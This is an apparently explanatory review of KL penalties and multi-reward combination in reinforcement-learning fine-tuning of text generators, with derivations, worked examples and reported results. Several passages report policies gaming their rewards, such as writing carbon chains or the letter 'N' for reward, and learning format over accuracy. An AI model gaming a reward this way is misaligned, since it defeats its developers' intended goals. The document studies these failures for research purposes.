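| Notes in an overlong repetition | 63.3% | 0.02% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Melodies starting on the key's home note | 0.9% | 28.7% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 73.8% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 59.4% |

A network trained on the rules alone drifted much further from the starting model than the versions tied to it. The starting model gave the network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026, which is the chance of picking any one of the 38 possible tokens at random.

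In 192 pairwise ratings on Mechanical Turk, listeners significantly preferred the melodies from all three versions tied to the starting model to those from the starting model itself. They did not hear the network trained on the rules alone, so the ratings do not measure how much the tie helped. One of the three versions added the starting model's log-probability to the reward but left out the part of the KL divergence that encourages variety. Listeners rated it about as highly as the Ψ-learning version.

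The molecule task shows a limit of the method. The network wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the reward was higher for valid strings and for properties useful in drugs. The share of valid strings rose only from 30.3% to 35.8%. A measure of how well a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water rose from 2.07 to 4.21, but an overall score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although it was part of the reward. The trained policy tended to write simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Carbon was already very likely under the starting model, so writing more of it added little to the KL divergence. The researchers also had to add penalties by hand after they saw that a model could earn reward by writing long chains of carbon or the single letter "N".

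Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using a reward model's scores as the reward. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it encourages variety, it limits covariate shift by keeping the policy's outputs similar to those on which the reward model is reliable, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic when the reward measures only style.

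### Where the penalty leads

Let P(y) be the policy's probability of writing text y, and P₀(y) the starting model's. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward r(y) with

r(y) − β log( P(y) / P₀(y) )

Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has raised a text's probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and multiplying it by β gives 0.14, so the text's reward falls by 0.14. If the policy had instead halved the probability, the reward would rise by 0.07. The penalty therefore discourages the policy from moving the probability in either direction.

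The new reward depends on the network's parameters, which policy gradient methods normally don't allow. Korbak and colleagues showed that this is harmless here because the extra term in the gradient, −β times the average of ∇log P(y), is zero. The average is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline is safe.

The average of the penalized reward is

J = Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ P(y) log( P(y) / P₀(y) )

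To find the policy that maximizes it, define a new distribution P* by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

P*(y) = P₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( P*(y) / P₀(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels every P₀, which leaves

J = β log Z − β KL(P ‖ P*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when P equals P*.

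Suppose the starting model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to three headlines, A, B and C, and the metric gives them rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The rewards for A and B are correct, but C deserves only 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.364 | 0.356 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.376 | 0.363 |
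| Optimum at β = 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.418 | 0.373 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.714 | 0.245 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

Without the penalty, the best policy always writes C. A strong penalty keeps C rare but also prevents most of the useful shift from A to B. At β = 0.3, more of that shift occurs and average quality is higher. Once β falls below about 0.12, C becomes more likely than B, but the average reward keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

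The penalty does not measure whether C is good. If C were an excellent headline that the starting model rarely wrote, β = 1 would suppress it just as much. The penalty also gives little protection against an error the starting model already favours. If B and C swapped starting probabilities, C would end up with 43% even at β = 1. Carbon had the same advantage of a high starting probability in the molecule task.

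The penalty works best against nonsense that the starting model would almost never write. REINFORCE moved GPT-2 policies to KL divergences of 65 to 117 from the starting model. At β = 0.1, the penalty would have subtracted 6.5 to 12 points from their reward, when a text could earn at most 1. The penalty also preserves variety among equally good texts, because two texts with the same reward have the same relative odds in P* as in the starting model.

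The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion with a network that could represent P* exactly. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this optimum on a sentiment task by drawing many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by exp(r/β), then compared their policies with it. After 2 million training samples, the policies earned noticeably less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

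### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) pointed out that P* has this form. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) stands in for how well a text fits the evidence, and P* is the posterior. Training the policy to approach P* is then variational inference, a standard technique, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is the same.

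In this interpretation, β sets how strongly to trust the metric. In the example, C scores 0.6 more than A, which counts as evidence for C of 1.8 to 1 at β = 1 and 403 to 1 at β = 0.1. There is no theory for choosing between these values for BLEU or ROUGE, and the paper acknowledges that the Bayesian view so far offers little help in choosing such settings.

The reading separates the question of which distribution of texts one wants from the question of how to produce it, whereas reward maximization combines them. One could train the model to reach P*, or leave it unchanged and filter its outputs. The reading also distinguishes choosing the wrong target from failing to approximate the target. A policy at β = 0.1 that writes C 59% of the time is an example of the first failure, because it approximates the wrong target perfectly.

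Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this problem. They say that reward maximization without a KL term degrades text, while methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well, and they conclude that the divergence must explain the success. This conclusion is too strong for short training runs. For example, Chang and colleagues' models improved at following instructions mainly because BLEU provided useful information about their answers.

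### Distribution matching

Distribution matching defines a target distribution and trains the policy towards it. The target can include proportions, which a reward for single texts cannot express. For example, Korbak and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write biographies so that half would mention a woman. If 10% of the starting model's biographies mentioned a woman, multiplying the probability of each of these by 9 and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 would give the target. The two groups would then be equally likely, and texts within each group would keep their relative probabilities.

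Training samples texts from the policy and gives each an advantage of

(target probability / policy's probability) − 1

In the headline example, suppose the target is the optimum at β = 1 and the policy is still the starting model. The advantages are about −0.07 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.70 for C. They shrink as the policy approaches the target and are all zero once the policy matches it. Under reward maximization, C would keep a positive advantage until the policy produced only C.

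One usually knows the target only up to the constant Z, so the program estimates Z and uses the estimate as the baseline. Korbak and colleagues tested the effect of this baseline on the task of including the word "amazing", with batches of 256 texts. The version with a baseline reached a 50% success rate after about a million samples, while the version without one never reached that rate.

They also compared the KL penalty to distribution matching on the six tasks in which every text should meet a condition. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, but variety still fell and training was very unstable. Distribution matching stayed closer to the starting model and preserved more variety. The other paper, which has the same first author, calls the two approaches' results "comparable".

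The two methods had different target distributions, though. In the target for distribution matching, every text met the condition. The KL penalty's target depends on β. "Amazing" appears in about one in 10,000 texts from the starting model, and at β = 0.1 only 69% of texts in the KL penalty's target would contain it. "WikiLeaks" is ten times rarer, and only 18% would contain it. The comparison therefore tests the choice of target as well as the training method.

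### The direction of the KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Training with the KL penalty minimizes the reverse direction, KL(P ‖ P*), which averages over texts generated by the policy P. Distribution matching minimizes the forward direction, KL(P* ‖ P), which averages over texts from the target P*. Next-token training also minimizes the forward direction, with the reference texts in place of the target.

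Suppose the target gives two headlines a probability of 0.5 each. A policy that always writes one of them has a reverse divergence of 0.69 but an infinite forward divergence, because it never writes the other. A policy that gives each headline 0.4 and assigns the remaining 0.2 to nonsense has a forward divergence of 0.22 but an infinite reverse divergence, because the target never produces the nonsense. The reverse divergence therefore penalizes lost variety only lightly, as the forward divergence does with some bad text. If the network could match the target exactly, minimizing either divergence would lead to the same policy.

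GRPO's penalty is a reverse divergence too, measured from the starting model, as *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) explains in a study of how models lose variety. GRPO estimates it from the policy's own samples. With u as the starting model's probability divided by the policy's, *MT-R1-Zero* gives the estimate as

u − log u − 1

This is never negative, and over many samples from the policy it averages to KL(P ‖ P₀).

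Papers do not always agree on what to call the KL penalty. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) calls GRPO's penalty a forward KL approximation and prints the formula with the ratio inverted. That version would measure the forward divergence only if the samples came from the starting model, but GRPO samples from the policy.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies a flaw in the standard implementation. GRPO penalizes each token only for its own divergence from the starting model, but choosing a token also changes what the policy writes next and how far those later tokens diverge. The paper accounts for this effect. In mathematics experiments, the correction raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right, and reduced drift and loss of entropy.

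### Choosing β

The optimum depends only on r/β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's texts, then used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. The same values would keep the trained model much closer to the starting model if the rewards were BLEU scores between 0 and 1, which may differ by only a few hundredths.

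Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the starting model. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL divergence and let a program adjust β. After each step it computes

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL

limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × error. If the target is 6 and the current KL is 9, the error of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Their target was 6 for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. Spread over a 24-token continuation, 10 means that the policy typically gives each token it writes about 1.5 times the starting model's probability.

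GRPO complicates the choice of β because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. For the four headlines, that standard deviation is 0.15, so a β of 0.001 acts like 0.00015 on the original reward scale. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 between two texts would multiply the odds between them by about 10²⁹ at the optimum. A penalty this small can slow the policy's drift, but it barely changes the policy that long training would eventually reach.

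The results in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) are consistent with this. Adding a penalty with β = 0.001, the default in its software, left a model's performance about the same as under plain GRPO. At β = 0.1, performance fell by more than five percentage points. *GuirlVG* (2025), on models that locate items on a computer screen, also found GRPO highly sensitive to β. It got its best results by multiplying each output's penalty by the output's reward divided by the maximum reward, which gives the penalty more weight for higher-scoring outputs.

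### Why many recipes leave the penalty out

*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, drops the penalty. It argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning, so there is no reason to keep it close. DAPO also rewards only correct final answers, which are harder to fake than a high score from a reward model. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) makes the same argument about reasoning. *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also omits the penalty, but justifies this only as "common practice".

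Dropping the penalty also saves computation, since it requires the starting model's probability for every token. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues avoided storing a second model by training only small add-on modules called adapters, which can be switched off to restore the starting model. They saw no forgetting on languages they had not trained on, and attribute this to the penalty. But the adapters may also have helped, since they leave the original weights frozen.

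The argument for dropping the penalty when rewarding correct answers does not apply to metric rewards, which are much easier to exploit. MT-R1-Zero nevertheless removed the penalty (β = 0) when training translation models on BLEU and COMETKiwi, because it kept the policy from exploring outputs of different lengths. With BLEU as the reward metric, its 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.3 BLEU on Chinese-to-English translation but lost 2.9 points on both COMETKiwi and xCOMET. A penalty might have prevented that loss, or it might only have made all three changes smaller.

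### Training with and without the penalty

Most direct comparisons come from tasks other than writing. *APO* (2025) trained models that reason about images and text. Without the penalty, the models learned faster and scored higher on reasoning at most points in training, but their reasoning gradually got worse later, and they did consistently worse on general benchmarks. Earlier, Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of their language-model runs, so the size of this trade-off depends on the model and task.

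In image generation, *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reached the same score of 0.93 on the rewarded measure after 3,300 training steps, whether β was 0.01 or there was no penalty. The penalized model scored better on most measures that training had not rewarded. The same result would be desirable with a metric such as ROUGE, but it may not carry over because image models have different weaknesses from text generators.

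Whether the penalty prevents collapse depends on which model it measures distance from. *Think over Trajectories* (2026) trained a video generator to draw journeys on maps, and the generator's outputs collapsed without a penalty. Penalizing distance from a recent copy of the policy could make this worse, because the copy drifted too, but penalizing distance from the fixed starting model kept the drawings stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained networks from scratch, so they had no useful starting model to preserve. A penalty for moving away from the policy that wrote the current batch, which limits the size of each step but not the total distance, was enough to stop GRPO from collapsing when rewards were rare.

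Stopping training early also limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a comparison between an explicit KL penalty and stopping once the policy reached a given KL divergence from the starting model. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the training reward but no higher on the true reward it stood for. If the same holds for BLEU and ROUGE, a penalized run's higher score at a given KL divergence is not evidence of better text.

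## Combining rewards that pull against each other

A KL penalty turns the reward into a sum of two terms, one for the metric and one for staying close to the starting model. Researchers often add more terms because each metric leaves out some part of quality. ROUGE, for example, does not measure grammar. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, rewarded summaries whose sentences follow logically from the reference summary, and found that very short sentences earned misleadingly high scores. A second reward can penalize flaws that the first does not measure, but the two rewards may conflict.

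### When two rewards conflict

Two rewards conflict if, among the Pareto-optimal outputs available to the policy, raising one must lower the other. An output is Pareto-optimal if no other available output does better on one reward and at least as well on the other. For example, brevity and coverage do not conflict while a summary still contains padding, because cutting the padding shortens the summary without losing any facts. Once the padding is gone, every further cut removes a fact, which raises brevity but lowers coverage.

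Metrics can also differ in scale. If one runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the second dominates their sum, but dividing it by 100 fixes that. Rescaling can't resolve a conflict between goals, such as including twenty facts and staying within ten words.

Whether two rewards conflict depends on which outputs the policy can find. Across all possible texts, BLEU and ROUGE-L do not conflict, because the reference text gets the top score on both. But a policy that cannot produce the reference may have to choose between an output with a higher BLEU score and one with a higher ROUGE-L score.

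*Learning as Conversation* (2022) reports a clearer conflict in a chatbot that teaches users about a topic. Rewarding only coverage of the topic made its conversations so incoherent that it performed worse than the baseline model. Rewarding only coherence made them less informative.

### Three texts and two criteria

Suppose a policy can write three summaries of an article. Summary A includes every important fact but is far too long, B is short but has almost no content, and C is fairly short and includes about half the facts. The last column shows the reward from an all-or-nothing gate, which is 1 if both scores are at least 0.4 and 0 otherwise.

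| Text | Coverage | Brevity | Equal-weight sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1 |

C is Pareto-optimal, but no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. With a weight of w on coverage and 1 − w on brevity, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C always scores 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always scores higher than C. On a graph of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and no point below that line can have the highest weighted sum. If C scored 0.55 on both criteria, it would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

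A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both criteria, which beats C, even though every summary it writes fails one criterion completely. Multiplying the two averages still ranks the policy above C, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and C scores 0.20. To detect the failure, one has to multiply each summary's scores before averaging, which gives the policy a score of zero.

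Whether C is better depends on the use. A reader who receives one summary probably needs both qualities, but a website that shows a long and a short version side by side might do better with A and B.

### Weighted sums

The simplest combination multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, used one to train a chatbot on conversations between two copies of itself:

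r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The reward r₁ is high if a dull response such as "I have no idea" is unlikely to follow the reply, and r₂ is high if a speaker's consecutive turns differ in meaning. The reward r₃ is high if the reply is likely given the previous turns and the previous turn is likely given the reply.

People compared the chatbot with its starting model, which had already been trained on a score like r₃. They preferred the chatbot's single replies only slightly more often (40% to 36%), but found them easier to answer (52% to 23%) and preferred its five-turn conversations by 72% to 12%. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the two added rewards and how much from training through whole conversations.

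Li, Monroe and colleagues chose the weights by hand and report results for only one set. They acknowledge a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition, since the chatbot sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic. The speakers could also get stuck in a loop, repeatedly asking each other's name and age. Because r₂ compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker, it did not penalize this loop, and changing its weight would not have helped.

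In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) combined ROUGE-L with BERTScore, giving each a weight of 0.5. The table shows their results on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

| Training | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training only | 29.46 | 62.77 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 33.89 | 60.11 |
| BERTScore reward | 30.96 | 66.93 |
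| Equal-weight sum | 33.61 | 65.01 |

The policy trained on the summed reward kept 94% of the ROUGE-L gain and 54% of the BERTScore gain. It scored higher on both metrics than choosing at random between the two single-reward policies, which would have averaged 32.43 on ROUGE-L and 63.52 on BERTScore.

Despite their good scores, the summaries from the combined reward were highly repetitive. About 50% of their five-word sequences were repeats, compared with 22% after training on BERTScore alone. In a human evaluation, people found summaries from the BERTScore reward more fluent than those from ROUGE-L mixed with next-token training (54.0% to 31.7%), but the evaluation did not include the sum of the two metrics.

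With GRPO, researchers have returned to weighted sums of metrics. In *RVLF*, Rao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used λ × BLEU + (1 − λ) × ROUGE-L as the reward for translating sign language videos into text. Reinforcement learning raised a supervised model's score by 2.4 BLEU on a Chinese dataset. This gain does not show that either metric corrected the other's faults, because both compare the output with the same reference sentence and the researchers also used them for evaluation.

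### Alternating between rewards

Pasunuru and Bansal wanted to avoid choosing weights. They trained on one reward for one small batch of articles and on the other reward for the next. With self-critical training, the updates are

(r₁(sample) − r₁(greedy)) ∇log P(sample)

(r₂(sample) − r₂(greedy)) ∇log P(sample)

If the policy changes little between two batches, an update on r₁ followed by one on r₂ has about the same average effect as a single update on r₁ + r₂. Alternation therefore behaves much like an equal-weight sum, and a reward that varies more between texts still has more influence. Using r₁ for three batches in every four is like giving it a weight of 0.75. In the three-text example, alternation favours A and B over C, as a sum does.

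The researchers alternated ROUGE-L with their entailment reward, which favors sentences that follow from the reference summary. To stop short sentences from scoring too high, they multiplied the entailment score by the length of the output divided by that of the reference. A summary a fifth as long as the reference keeps only a fifth of its entailment score. But this ratio has no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference has its entailment score doubled.

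| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training only | 39.41 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.99 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entailment reward | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| Alternating between the two | 40.37 | 37.13 | 19.94 |

Alternating between the rewards produced a higher ROUGE-L score than training on ROUGE-L alone, so these rewards mostly complemented each other. In a test with 100 articles, people preferred summaries from a similar two-reward model to those from an earlier system, by 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability. The test did not include a model trained on a single reward, so it does not show that using two rewards improved the writing.

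### Letting an algorithm choose the next reward

*DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) uses a bandit algorithm to choose which reward to train on next. The algorithm keeps trying all the rewards but picks the ones that have worked best more often. After picking a reward, it trains the policy on it for a set number of steps, then scores the policy on all the metrics using validation data. It rescales each score to between 0 and 1 based on that metric's recent scores. The higher the average of these rescaled scores, the more likely the algorithm is to pick that reward again.

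The researchers tested the method on writing questions about a passage. The possible rewards were ROUGE-L, the estimated probability that the generated question paraphrases the reference question, and the probability that a question-answering model answers the generated question correctly.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Paraphrase | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training only | 46.39 | 28.83 | 54.25 |
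| Correct-answer reward only | 46.65 | 30.03 | 57.60 |
| Alternating all three | 46.75 | 30.03 | 56.51 |
| Choosing at random | 46.75 | 30.04 | 56.56 |
| Bandit | 46.80 | 30.15 | 56.92 |

The bandit's lead over random choice is at most 0.36 points. Human ratings of 200 outputs are stronger evidence for the bandit. It averaged 4.56 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.40 for alternation, though the two were almost equal on coherence (4.49 and 4.48).

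Pasunuru and colleagues did not compare the bandit with a weighted sum. They argued that testing 100 values for each of n weights would take 100ⁿ training runs. But a single run with equal weights would have been a useful comparison, particularly because the bandit's payoff also weights the rescaled metrics equally.

In a second version, a controller regularly identifies the metric furthest behind, and a separate bandit chooses the reward most likely to raise it. When ROUGE-L was behind, this bandit often chose the other two rewards. Training on the paraphrase reward alone had raised ROUGE-L slightly more than training on ROUGE-L itself (46.68 versus 46.64).

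### When a policy learns the easiest part

A policy may improve one component of a summed reward but not another, even when the two do not conflict. Suppose that 1% of its answers to hard questions are correct and 40% are in the required format. A group of eight answers then has only an 8% chance of including both correct and incorrect answers, but a 98% chance of including both right and wrong formats. Nearly all the differences in reward come from the format, so GRPO mainly trains the policy to follow the format. The molecule-writing policy from 2017 similarly raised one rewarded property while another fell.

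In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train language models on multiple-choice science questions, with one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GPQA, a set of very difficult four-option science questions.

| Training | Right format | Right answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.0% | 33.9% | 16.5% |
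| Sum of the rewards | 88.0% | 29.9% | 27.5% |
| Product of the rewards | 84.8% | 28.8% | 24.1% |

Training on the sum of the format and accuracy rewards improved format by 40 points but lowered accuracy by 4. The two rewards are compatible, since an answer can be both correct and well formatted. The policy may have just learned the easier one, but training on the product, which gives credit for format only when the answer is right, lowered accuracy slightly more. Even the product often rewards a well-formatted guess, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

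The four-point drop in accuracy is also small. It amounts to 18 of 448 answers, and some of it may be chance. On the easier ScienceQA questions, the summed reward raised accuracy by 1.8 points and format by 55 points. The evidence that training on format damaged the answers is therefore weaker than the evidence that format improved far more than accuracy.

A policy can also increase its reward by getting worse at something that no component measures. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems in ten languages, with rewards for correct answers and format but not for language. Training reduced the share of Chinese questions it answered correctly and in Chinese from 21.0% to 0.7%, and raised the equivalent share for English from 28.2% to 30.9%. The policy had drifted towards English, in which it reasons best.

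### Products and all-or-nothing gates

A product makes every component necessary:

r = r₁ᵃ × r₂ᵇ

The exponents a and b act as weights. In the three-text example, texts A and B score zero and C scores highest whenever both exponents are positive. BLEU also uses a product, multiplying its precisions by the brevity penalty.

Scores that are multiplied together must not be negative. MetricX runs from −25 to 0, so two very poor scores of −20 would give a product of 400, higher than the 0 from two perfect scores.

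A gate is stricter than a product because it gives no reward unless every component reaches its threshold. Fan and colleagues used one to stop the model from drifting into English. An answer received a reward of 1 if it was correct, had the right format and was written entirely in the language of the question, including its reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

The disadvantage of the gate is that a policy may rarely pass it. If the policy writes C 1% of the time and samples eight texts per prompt, 92% of the groups contain only A and B. Every reward in those groups is zero, so under GRPO the policy learns nothing from them. The product has the same problem here because A and B each score exactly zero on one criterion. With less extreme scores, the product would still distinguish between failures. Scores of (1, 0.1) give 0.10 and scores of (1, 0.05) give 0.05, while the gate gives both texts zero.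 The weighted sum does provide a signal, but in this example it scores C below A and B, so training makes C less likely.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 20.3% of the Arabic questions in one benchmark correctly, but only 0.3% both correctly and in Arabic. Fan and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They first trained the model on 300 worked examples in each of the ten training languages. During reinforcement learning, they then added the beginning of a worked solution to each prompt as a hint. At step t of a schedule lasting T steps, the share of the solution shown was

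½ (1 + cos(πt/T))

This starts at 100%, falls to 50% halfway through and ends at zero. The researchers withdrew the hints earlier for languages in which the policy was already finding enough successful answers. The timing matters because, in a preliminary experiment, a policy that had hints throughout training earned higher rewards but did worse on tests without hints and gave repetitive answers.

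| Training | Right answer in the right language |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.0% |
| GRPO without a language reward | 3.3% |
| GRPO with a language reward | 26.3% |
| Gate with hints | 28.6% |

Most of the improvement came from simply rewarding the model for reasoning in the user's language, and the full method with hints added 2.3 points. The results also show that rewards can conflict because of a model's limited ability. Prompting a smaller Qwen model to reason in the user's language lowered its accuracy, but a person equally good at mathematics in Arabic and English would not face that trade-off.

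### Minimum levels with adjustable multipliers

Another approach is to maximize one reward while requiring another to reach a minimum level c. Training then maximizes

r₀ + m (r₁ − c)

where the multiplier m is never negative. A program raises m when the average of r₁ is below c and lowers it when the average is above. If c is 0.45, the current average is 0.25 and the step size is 0.5, m rises by 0.5 × 0.20, for example from 1.0 to 1.1. When r₁ stays comfortably above its minimum, m falls to zero and r₁ no longer affects training.

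Moskovitz and colleagues applied this idea in 2023 to language models with several rule-based rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method and tests a version with a single reward model. The researchers first train policies on the reward without a KL penalty. They compare the reward with a more trusted measure of quality to find the level beyond which raising the reward stops helping. They then train a new policy to reach that level while staying close to the starting model. This limits the harm from an imperfect metric, but only if the trusted measure is sound.

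Even with a limit on an average, a policy can still write bad summaries. In the three-text example, suppose training maximizes average coverage while brevity must average at least 0.45. A policy that always writes C meets the limit with a coverage of 0.45. But the optimal policy under this limit writes A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time, for an average coverage of 0.55, although both are bad summaries.

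Limiting the share of failures avoids this. If at least 95% of the summaries must score 0.4 or more on brevity, the best policy writes C 95% of the time and A the other 5%.

### Training separate policies and combining them

Instead of combining the rewards, one can train a policy on each reward and combine the policies. *Rewarded soups* (2023) averages their parameters after training:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

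If a parameter is 2.0 in one policy and 1.0 in the other, it becomes 1.5 at λ = 0.5. Changing λ produces a different trade-off without further training. The paper describes the resulting models as Pareto-optimal and reports that experiments on several large tasks supported the method. However, averaging the parameters of a policy that writes A and one that writes B may not produce a policy that writes C, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its parameters.

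PRISM, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, combines the raw scores for the next token instead, both during training and in use. One shared network acts as several policies, depending on which learned prefix it receives. Each positive policy trains on one reward, and a negative policy learns to write texts that fail on any of them. For two rewards, the combined raw score of each token is

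z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ − γz⁻

where z₁ and z₂ come from the positive policies, z⁻ comes from the negative one, and α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1.

The paper's derivation implies that the negative policy is essential to the target. Without it, the ideal combined policy is proportional to P₀(y) exp((α₁r₁ + α₂r₂)/β), which is exactly the optimum of a weighted sum with a KL penalty, so C would still rank below A and B. Subtracting a penalty for failure can change the ranking. Suppose α₁ and α₂ are equal and the penalty is 1 minus the lower of a text's two scores. At γ = 0.5, C ranks first with 0.40, against 0.25 for A and B. At γ = 0.05, the value the researchers used when testing different weights, C still ranks last with 0.445, against 0.475. Their negative policy uses a different penalty, so these numbers only illustrate the principle.

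On a benchmark of software tool use, PRISM reached 53.5% accuracy by the benchmark's own standard, compared with 51.3% for a sum of rewards and 51.0% for a product. Removing the negative policy gave PRISM the same ideal target as the sum and lowered its accuracy only to 52.8%, so most of its advantage over the sum probably came from how the policies trained. The comparison gave every method the same number of steps, but PRISM uses more computation per step, in proportion to the number of policies.

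One of the reported gains is too large. The paper reports a lead of 8.0 points over the strongest competitor for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the science questions. That figure depends on a GPQA average of 58.45, but the calculation that fits every other row of the table gives 47.62. With this correction, the lead is 2.6 points.

### Choosing the trade-off and checking it

None of these methods can determine how much coverage is worth giving up for brevity. They differ in where someone makes that choice.

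| Method | Who or what sets the trade-off |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The researcher, through weights chosen before training |
| Alternation | The researcher, through each reward's share of the batches |
| Bandit | An algorithm, which follows a payoff that the researcher defines |
| Product or gate | The researcher, through exponents or thresholds |
| Minimum levels | The researcher sets the levels and an algorithm adjusts the multipliers |
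| Separate policies | Anyone who runs the model, by changing the weights after training |

Minimum levels are often the easiest to discuss with people outside the research team. An editor can say that no more than one summary in twenty should exceed 60 words, but would struggle to say whether to give brevity a weight of 0.3 or 0.4.

To check a choice of weights, researchers can train policies with several weightings and plot the average of one reward against the average of the other. They can discard any policy that another beats on both rewards. The remaining points show how much one reward falls as the other rises. Where the curve through these points is steep, a small loss in the reward on the horizontal axis brings a large gain in the other.

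If the points cluster at the two ends, the weighted sum may be missing compromises such as C. In the three-text example, the best policy switches from always writing B to always writing A as the weight on coverage passes 0.5. A KL penalty makes the switch gradual. If the starting model writes each text a third of the time and β is 0.1, the optimum at equal weights writes A and B 38% of the time each and C 23% of the time, which is still less often than before training.

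With a weighted sum, each point on the plot needs its own training run. With separate policies, the plot takes much less computation because one can try new weights without retraining. Liang and colleagues tested three settings, each of which gave one policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25. Each measure was highest in the setting that favoured its policy.

C looks the same as an even mixture of A and B on a plot of averages, so researchers should also report how many individual texts meet every criterion. In the experiments on science questions, a small DeepSeek model was trained on the product of the two rewards. Of its GPQA responses, 27.7% had the right format and 30.8% had the right answer, but only 9.6% had both. People can then read outputs from a few points on the plot and say which trade-off they prefer. They may also notice faults, such as repetition, that neither reward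 measures.

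## Putting several rewards on one scale

When GRPO is trained on a weighted sum of rewards, each reward's influence depends on its weight and on how much it varies within a group of outputs sampled for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward before it updates the policy, so a reward that is the same for every output has no effect, however large its weight. Rescaling two rewards to run from 0 to 1 and weighting them equally therefore does not give them equal influence, because they can still vary by different amounts within the group.

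Suppose four headlines for one article have the ROUGE-L scores below, and a second reward is 1 if a headline is within the word limit and 0 otherwise. We can add the two rewards and normalize the total by its group mean and standard deviation, as GRPO does, or normalize each reward separately and then add the results.

| Headline | ROUGE-L | Within limit | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
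|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.34 |
| B | 0.32 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.34 | 0 | −1.02 | −0.55 |
| D | 0.36 | 0 | −0.98 | 0.34 |

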